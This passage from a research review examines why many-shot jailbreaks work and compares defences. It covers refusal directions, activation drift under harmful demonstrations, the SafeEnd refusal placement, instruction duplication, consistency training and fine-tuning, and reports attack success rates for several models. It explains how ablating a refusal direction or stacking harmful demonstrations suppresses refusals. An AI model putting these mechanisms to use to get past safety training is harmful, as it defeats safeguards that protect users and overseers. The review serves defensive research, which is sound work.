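Researchers computed candidate directions in the models' activations at many layers and token positions, then kept the one that had the most effect on refusals. Removing this direction from the activations made models answer many harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, such as listing the health benefits of yoga. These results show that the direction causally affects refusal, at least when researchers intervene this strongly.

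Later work suggests that refusal is less simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found the same year that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A model may therefore still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. This is the closest parallel to an instruction that remains readable inside the model after examples have displaced it.

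### What harmful demonstrations do to a request

A many-shot jailbreak might work by weakening either of these signals. Chen and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful demonstrations. They used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which activations varied most across harmful and harmless requests without demonstrations. They then projected the last-token activations from the jailbreak prompts onto those two directions.

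After one demonstration, the request was still among the harmful ones. It moved steadily towards the harmless ones as demonstrations were added, and after 16 it was clearly on the harmless side.

The drift is visible in this plot, but a request's position does not predict individual answers well. If position determined the answer, 16 demonstrations should have been enough for nearly every attack to succeed. In the same study, 32 demonstrations led Qwen to give harmful answers only 22% of the time by one report and 39.5% by another.

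The plot also leaves out thousands of other dimensions. The requests that define it were short and stood alone, but each demonstration makes the prompt longer and gives it a question-and-answer format. Either change could move the activations, regardless of what the demonstrations contain. Adding the same number of harmless demonstrations would be a useful control. The two dimensions also do not separate harmfulness from refusal, so the plot cannot show whether the model stopped recognising the harm or only became less inclined to refuse.

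Chen and colleagues explain the drift as implicit fine-tuning. On this account, reading harmful demonstrations affects a model much as a brief round of training on them would, except that the effect ends with the conversation. Actual training on N demonstrations would change the weights θ to

θ − α × (∇L₁ + ∇L₂ + … + ∇L_N)

where Lᵢ measures how badly the model predicts the answer in demonstration i, ∇Lᵢ is the change in weights that would make that prediction worse fastest, and α sets the size of the step.

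A prompt leaves the weights alone, but attention changes what the next part of each layer receives. One can describe the result mathematically as a small, temporary change to that part's weights. For the activations Z of the final request, the researchers derive a shift of about

ΔZ ≈ −(η / N) × (∇Z·∇L₁ + ∇Z·∇L₂ + … + ∇Z·∇L_N)

where η is the size of the implied training step and ∇Z describes how the activations respond to changes in the weights.

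This is a first-order approximation, which treats a curve as a straight line. It is accurate only for small changes, and the difference between refusing and complying may not be small. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation also omits details of a model's architecture and safety training.

A more basic gap is that the derivation does not prove that reading the demonstrations has the same effect as a training step. It defines the new activations as those the model would have after such a step, then calculates how far the step would move them. It relies on earlier theoretical work for the claim that the two effects are the same.

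The formula also doesn't explain why the drift grows as demonstrations are added. It divides the sum of their contributions by N, so similar demonstrations would produce the same shift however many there were, unless η also grew with their number. For example, if each demonstration contributes 0.1, the average is 0.1 / 1 = 0.1 for one demonstration and 1.6 / 16 = 0.1 for sixteen.

Implicit fine-tuning may still be a useful description, and it led Chen and colleagues to a defence that worked well in their tests. But the defence's success does not confirm the theory, because other explanations also predict that a demonstration of refusal would help.

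### Information that models represent but do not use

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, studied signals that are readable but have no apparent effect, which they call inert. They arranged unrelated words on an invisible grid or line and gave four open models long sequences in which each word was next to the one before it. (For lines, the sequences consisted of separate pairs of neighbours.) To see whether a model had picked up the arrangement, they compared the activations h for different words:

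E = sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over neighbouring words / sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all pairs

A low E means that neighbouring words have similar activations. E generally fell as the sequences got longer, so the models' activations came to reflect the arrangement.

The models reliably continued the sequence with a valid neighbour when it was in their unfinished reply. They did poorly when the same sequence was in the user's message and they had to start a new reply, even though their activations reflected the arrangement at least as well in this case.

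When a model continues its own unfinished reply, it can often do so correctly by copying a pair of words it has already seen, without using the grid. The result may therefore reflect how much more readily models continue a pattern when it is in the assistant's text, and not only a failure to use a representation. Experimenters also put the planted "EU" answers in the assistant's text.

In a second task, the models saw examples of a rule, such as replacing each word in a grid with the one two steps below it, and had to apply the rule to a new word, so they could not solve it by copying. On a 4-by-4 grid, they were right at most about 40% of the time. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so those models could often infer the rule when they were given the words' positions.

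However, the activations for the words reflected the grid less well in these examples than in the original sequence. So part of the problem was that the information had not reached the place where the model had to use it. Reasoning models such as GPT-5 did better when the words formed a line, but also failed on grids.

Lepori and colleagues show that a model can fail to use information in its activations even when researchers have not disabled any part of the model, which makes neglect more plausible. They did not test competing instructions, so their results don't show one task displacing another.

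### Predicting the crossover point

None of these signals has forecast the crossover point on unseen prompts. The belief model of Bigelow and colleagues comes closest, but it predicted crossover points for familiar personas at new steering strengths, using the models' answers and not a measurement of their activations. The evidence for the signals themselves is uneven:

| Signal | Readable | Predictive | Causal |
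|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and wrong rules (Jiao and colleagues) | Yes, both | Not shown | Slightly, through related heads |
| Winner of a system–user conflict (Balp-Straffon and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, for familiar conflicts | Yes, in four conflicts |
| Injected command (Abdelnabi and colleagues) | Yes | Apparently not | Not shown |
| Closeness to the Assistant (Lu and colleagues) | Yes | Moderately | Yes |
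| Refusal direction (Arditi and colleagues) | Yes | Not shown for demonstrations | Yes, strongly |
| Drift of a harmful request (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | Poorly | Not shown |
| Arrangement of words (Lepori and colleagues) | Yes | Not consistently | Not shown |

A proper test would measure an internal signal after two or four contrary examples, use it to predict how many examples it would take for the model to stop following an instruction not used to fit the method, and then add examples until the model switched. The prediction would have to be more accurate than one based only on how the model's answer probabilities had changed so far.

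If a displaced instruction can still be read from the model's internal signals, that fits both neglect and inertia. The strongest evidence for neglect so far is the "Hello" and "Greetings" result, where steering restored obedience, but competition could also explain it because the user's request opposed the instruction. Jiao and colleagues' experiment looks more like two tasks active at once, since both rival rules gained probability in the late layers.

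The evidence view is also consistent with a readable instruction, because a model that weighs two possibilities has to represent both. Unlike the neglect view, it predicts that the instruction's signal will weaken along with the instruction's odds as examples accumulate. The authority view makes no clear prediction about this signal, so testing it would also require measuring how the model represents each speaker's role.

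## What reminders, counterexamples and further training change

Each of the four explanations implies a different remedy. If an earlier task stays active, something should come between it and the answer. If the model treats examples as evidence, the prompt needs enough opposing evidence. If the model understands an instruction but has stopped using it, a reminder should help. If it misjudges who is speaking, it needs a clearer sign of the text's source. Most researchers tested these remedies to make models safer rather than to decide between the explanations, so some experiments changed two things at once.

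### Refusals and warnings

Suppose a developer puts 20 examples of refusals before a prompt that contains 205 examples of harmful compliance. The inertia view predicts little benefit because the refusals are the oldest examples, and the evidence view predicts little because they are heavily outnumbered. A written warning beside the question should work much better if the model has a tendency to refuse that it isn't using, or if the warning leads it to discount the examples.

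Anil and colleagues found that adding example refusals to the prompt reduced successful attacks on Claude 2.0 from 61% to 54%. Warning the model before and after the prompt that it might be tricked into violating its principles reduced them to 2%. Results were similar with fewer harmful examples.

A simple count explains the effect of the refusals fairly well. If each refusal cancelled one harmful answer, 205 examples would have the effect of 185. Based on the success rates at 128 and 205 examples, averaged over four topics, that would lower success by about 3 points, and the actual drop was 7. A count cannot explain the effect of the warnings. A more sophisticated evidence view could, because a conversation that someone may have written as a trick is weak evidence of how the assistant behaves, but that view is very close to the authority view.

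The comparison also changed content and position together. All the refusals came first, while one of the two warnings came after the question. Anil and colleagues did not test a warning placed only at the start, or refusals placed at the end.

Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that statements can also work at the start. Their role and task prompts, each one or two sentences long, raised the share of safe replies on AdvBench by an average of 19 and 16 percentage points, respectively. Adding refusals to either prompt did not raise it further on average. However, the attacks did not use long series of examples, and the researchers did not test refusals without a written statement.

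### One refusal at the end

Chen and colleagues, who had plotted how harmful demonstrations shift a model's activations, tested a defence called SafeEnd. It follows the user's question with one fixed exchange in which someone asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant briefly refuses.

If only the number of examples matters, one refusal should have little effect against 32 harmful examples, wherever it appears. The inertia view predicts a larger effect when the refusal comes last, because the latest example should count most. The neglect view predicts the same, because the refusal can then act as a reminder of the model's training just before it answers. The authority view makes no clear prediction, since the refusal exchange looks much like the examples it opposes.

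The researchers tested the same refusal in three positions on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the share of many-shot attacks that succeeded on two collections of harmful requests.

| Position of the refusal | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal added | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Start | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| Middle of the examples | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| After the question | 4.2% | 4.5% |

Only the position changed here, so the number of examples alone cannot explain the result. For comparison, Chen and colleagues used a version of the earlier defence with ten refusals, and attacks on HarmBench still succeeded 55.0% of the time.

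SafeEnd also worked on other models and attacks. PANDAS is a variant of the many-shot attack, while Crescendo and X-teaming work through a conversation. These are the HarmBench success rates without and with the defence:

| Model | Many-shot | PANDAS | Crescendo | X-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% → 4.2% | 68.0% → 4.5% | 77.0% → 0% | 60.0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% → 3.5% | 44.0% → 3.8% | 48.8% → 0% | 42.0% → 0% |
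| GPT-4o | 10.2% → 4.5% | 10.5% → 4.7% | 46.0% → 0% | 89.3% → 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% → 4.2% | 10.8% → 4.5% | 57.0% → 0% | 36.4% → 0% |

The paper reports that these results used 32 examples, but elsewhere it gives 63.5% as Llama's rate at 64 examples and 39.5% as Qwen's at 256, so the size of the improvement at 32 examples is uncertain. With the defence, success stayed at or below about 4% for Llama and Qwen as the number of examples rose from 32 to 256.

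The defence had small side effects. Llama wrongly refused 9.2% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a test of excessive caution, up from 9.0%. On a second such test, Qwen's rate rose from 1.6% to 3.2%. No model lost more than 0.7 points on any of seven tests of general ability and long-context reading. Chen and colleagues did not test the defence against attackers who adapt to it, or check whether it affects learning from many harmless examples.

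### Why the last refusal works

Chen and colleagues explain the defence with the same theory of implicit fine-tuning that they apply to the attack. They treat the refusal as a training step in the opposite direction, and a large one, because safety training has taught models to give similar refusals to many different requests. The total shift in the request's activations is then

ΔZ ≈ ΔZ(harmful examples) + ΔZ(refusal)

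This formula is a sum, which does not depend on order, so it does not explain why the refusal works better at the end. If the refusal caused an unusually large shift, it should also have helped more at the start, where it lowered success by only 5.5 points.

A more basic problem is that later text cannot change activations at earlier positions, so the added refusal cannot shift the request's activations. It can affect only later positions, including the one where the model starts its answer. The defence's success is therefore poor evidence for the theory, at least in this form.

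Recency alone does not explain the results either. If models just copied the latest reply, they would also have refused maths problems followed by the added refusal, but their maths scores hardly changed. The refusal seems to matter mainly when the request is harmful. This suggests models can still recognise the harm after reading the harmful examples, which fits the neglect view.

Another possibility is that the added exchange distracts the model from the harmful request, which is no longer the last question in the prompt. A reply that ignored the request would count as safe. The maths results show that models can return to an earlier question, but those prompts did not contain a long series of harmful answers.

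Testing a harmless exchange of the same length, placed after the question, would help to separate these explanations. If it worked as well as the refusal, interrupting the pattern or moving the request would be enough to produce the effect. Testing a written warning in the same place would allow a fair comparison between a statement and a demonstration.

### Repeating the instruction

If models sometimes fail to use an instruction they understand, repeating it should help even when nothing in the prompt opposes it. The inertia and evidence views do not predict much benefit without a competing task. The authority view suggests that repeating the instruction in the system message might work best, even when no other message contradicts it.

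In *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, Lavrenko (2026) tested seven models on 300 medical multiple-choice questions. The instruction asked them to reason under eight headings and not to choose an answer before the third. It appeared in the system message, before the question, after the question, or in some combination of these. On average, 90.22% of replies passed all eight automatic checks with one copy of the instruction, and 93.17% with two.

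The instruction's position mattered about as much as adding a second copy. The pass rate with a single copy was 92.6% when it came before the question, 89.3% when it came after and 88.8% when it was in the system message, so putting the instruction last did not by itself make it more effective. The best pair, with one copy in the system message and one after the question, reached 94.5%. A third copy brought no further gain.

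The second copy also raised the share of replies that settled on an answer too early from 1.5% to 2.3%, while accuracy stayed at 60.21%. In a blind comparison of 30 pairs where the checks had found an improvement, Lavrenko saw no difference in 20 and preferred the reply with two copies in the other ten.

This modestly supports the neglect view, but only for ordinary lapses, because the prompts contained no contrary examples. Reminders can also help for a while in longer conversations, as in the SEQUOR test, but they can backfire, as happened when Camassa and Shiller asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 about the coming answer.

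### Training for consistency

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way whether or not the prompt contains misleading text. This could work under all four views, since training can change how a model uses any part of its prompt. The views differ more on whether the benefit should extend to other kinds of misleading text. If models mainly misjudge who is speaking, learning to resist one kind should also help with others.

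Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, start with two copies of a model, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives a plain question and the student receives the same question with misleading text added. The student writes a reply, and for each token the researchers calculate

δ = log P(token | student, misleading prompt) − log P(token | teacher, plain prompt)

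If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.06, δ is log 10, or about 2.3. Training then makes that token less likely. The method is called on-policy because the student keeps writing new replies as it changes. The older supervised version trains the student to imitate a fixed set of the teacher's replies.

Across three models, on-policy training cut the rate at which they adopted a user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%. Supervised training cut it to 11.2%. The researchers also trained an attacking model separately against each defended model. It succeeded on about 12% of new harmful requests against Qwen3-4B and 4% against Qwen3-8B after supervised training, compared with 0% and 1% after on-policy training. (The paper's abstract puts the average success of the supervised defence at 87%, but the results imply about 95%.)

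On-policy training also preserved much more of gpt-oss-20b's general ability than supervised training against jailbreaks did, which reduced the model to single-digit accuracy on three tests of that ability. Han and colleagues tested single rewritten requests, not many-shot prompts, and they did not measure long-context ability or learning from examples.

Researchers can also train a model to keep its activations, rather than its replies, the same when misleading text is added to a request. If such text works by shifting the activations for the request, this training should prevent the failure directly. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares the two approaches on five models, using fixed attack templates and new harmful requests. Activation training did better on Qwen3-8B, reducing successful attacks from 62.6% to 0%, compared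 with 18.4% for training on replies. On gpt-oss-20b, training on replies did better, reducing successful attacks from 12.2% to 0%, compared with 4.5% for activation training.

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to learning from examples. They gave Gemma 3 27B up to 32 harmless facts about a person, which can lead a model to answer as that person. They trained it to ignore such facts about Adolf Hitler, then tested it on 43 other real and fictional figures. Training on replies stopped the model from adopting any of these identities, however many facts it was given, and preserved its good behaviour with harmless figures. One kind of activation training also stopped it from adopting identities but made its behaviour with harmless figures worse.

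None of the methods worked when the facts came after the question instead of before it. The model had apparently learned to resist facts only when they appeared in a familiar layout.

Training against one problem also had mixed effects on others. Training Gemma against jailbreaks reduced its sycophancy to 42% of the original level, even though its results on the jailbreak test hardly changed. But training it to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers raised the jailbreak success rate from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues think it had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. A general improvement in judging sources should not make jailbreaks more successful, so consistency training probably does not correct a single underlying weakness.

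### Whether training can lower the exponent

If safety training only lowers the starting odds of harmful behaviour, it should raise the intercept of the many-shot curve and leave the exponent unchanged. Anil and colleagues found this pattern even when they trained models against the attack. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery found that training can also lower the exponent.

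Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on about 4,000 prompts, including many-shot attacks, ordinary conversations and some number sequences. Each attack contained 8 to 65 demonstrations and was followed by a correct reply. Half of the attacks used invented speaker labels instead of the real role markers, to prepare the model for software that removes real markers from a user's text.

The table gives results with the invented labels. Each slope is the change in the logarithm of the harmful reply's score when the number of demonstrations doubles. A negative slope means that more demonstrations make the harmful reply more likely.

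| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as training | −0.022 | −0.013 |
| Harmful questions, second source | −0.003 | +0.003 |
| Harmful questions, third source | −0.007 | +0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.005 |

In three of the four tests, extra demonstrations no longer made the harmful reply more likely. The model also gave appropriate replies more often. With real markers and the longest prompts, their share rose from 54–79% to 96–99% on harmful questions. In the insults test, it rose from about 4% to about 98%.

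Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier study to the invented labels. Another possible reason is that they tested no more than 48 demonstrations, which was within the range covered in training, whereas Anil and colleagues tested beyond their training range. The curve might therefore not stay as flat in much longer prompts. For harmful questions from the same source as the training data, Ackerman and Panickssery project that attacks would start to work at about 256 demonstrations, well beyond the length they could test.

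The fine-tuning seems to have left ordinary in-context learning intact. Given up to 64 examples, the model learned to label each digit in a string as odd or even about as well as before. Its average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.85 to 7.73, a difference that could be due to chance. However, in long harmless conversations, two model judges preferred the original model's replies 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's about 20% of the time. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to a change in style.

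These results suggest that developers can make a model learn less from harmful examples without removing all of its ability to learn from examples. But the evidence comes from one small model and one main test of that ability, and the training data included similar number tasks to protect it.

Even without fine-tuning, replacing the role markers raised the share of appropriate replies to harmful questions to 99% or 100%, as the authority view would predict. However, the researchers suspect that this small model could not follow the invented labels, and changing the labels gave Claude 2.0 no such protection. They also tried adding vectors to the activations to mark text as the user's or the assistant's. These vectors either had too little effect or disrupted normal learning from the prompt, so a clearer internal signal of who is speaking did not help on its own.

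### How the four views fare

The table judges each view in its simplest form, in which evidence means a count of examples and training changes only the starting odds.

| Remedy and result | Earlier task stays active | Examples are evidence | Instruction goes unused | Source is misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals at the start help little (Anil and colleagues, Chen and colleagues) | Supported | Supported | Silent | Silent |
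| Warnings before and after help greatly (Anil and colleagues) | Silent | Contradicted | Supported | Supported |
| One refusal after the question helps greatly (Chen and colleagues) | Supported | Contradicted | Supported | Silent |
| A second copy of the instruction helps slightly (Lavrenko) | Silent | Silent | Weakly supported | Silent |
| Consistency training has mixed effects on other problems (Gautam and colleagues) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Contradicted |
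| Replacing role markers protects a small model (*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*) | Weakly contradicted | Silent | Silent | Weakly supported |
| Fine-tuning lowers the exponent (*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*) | Silent | Contradicted | Silent | Weakly supported |
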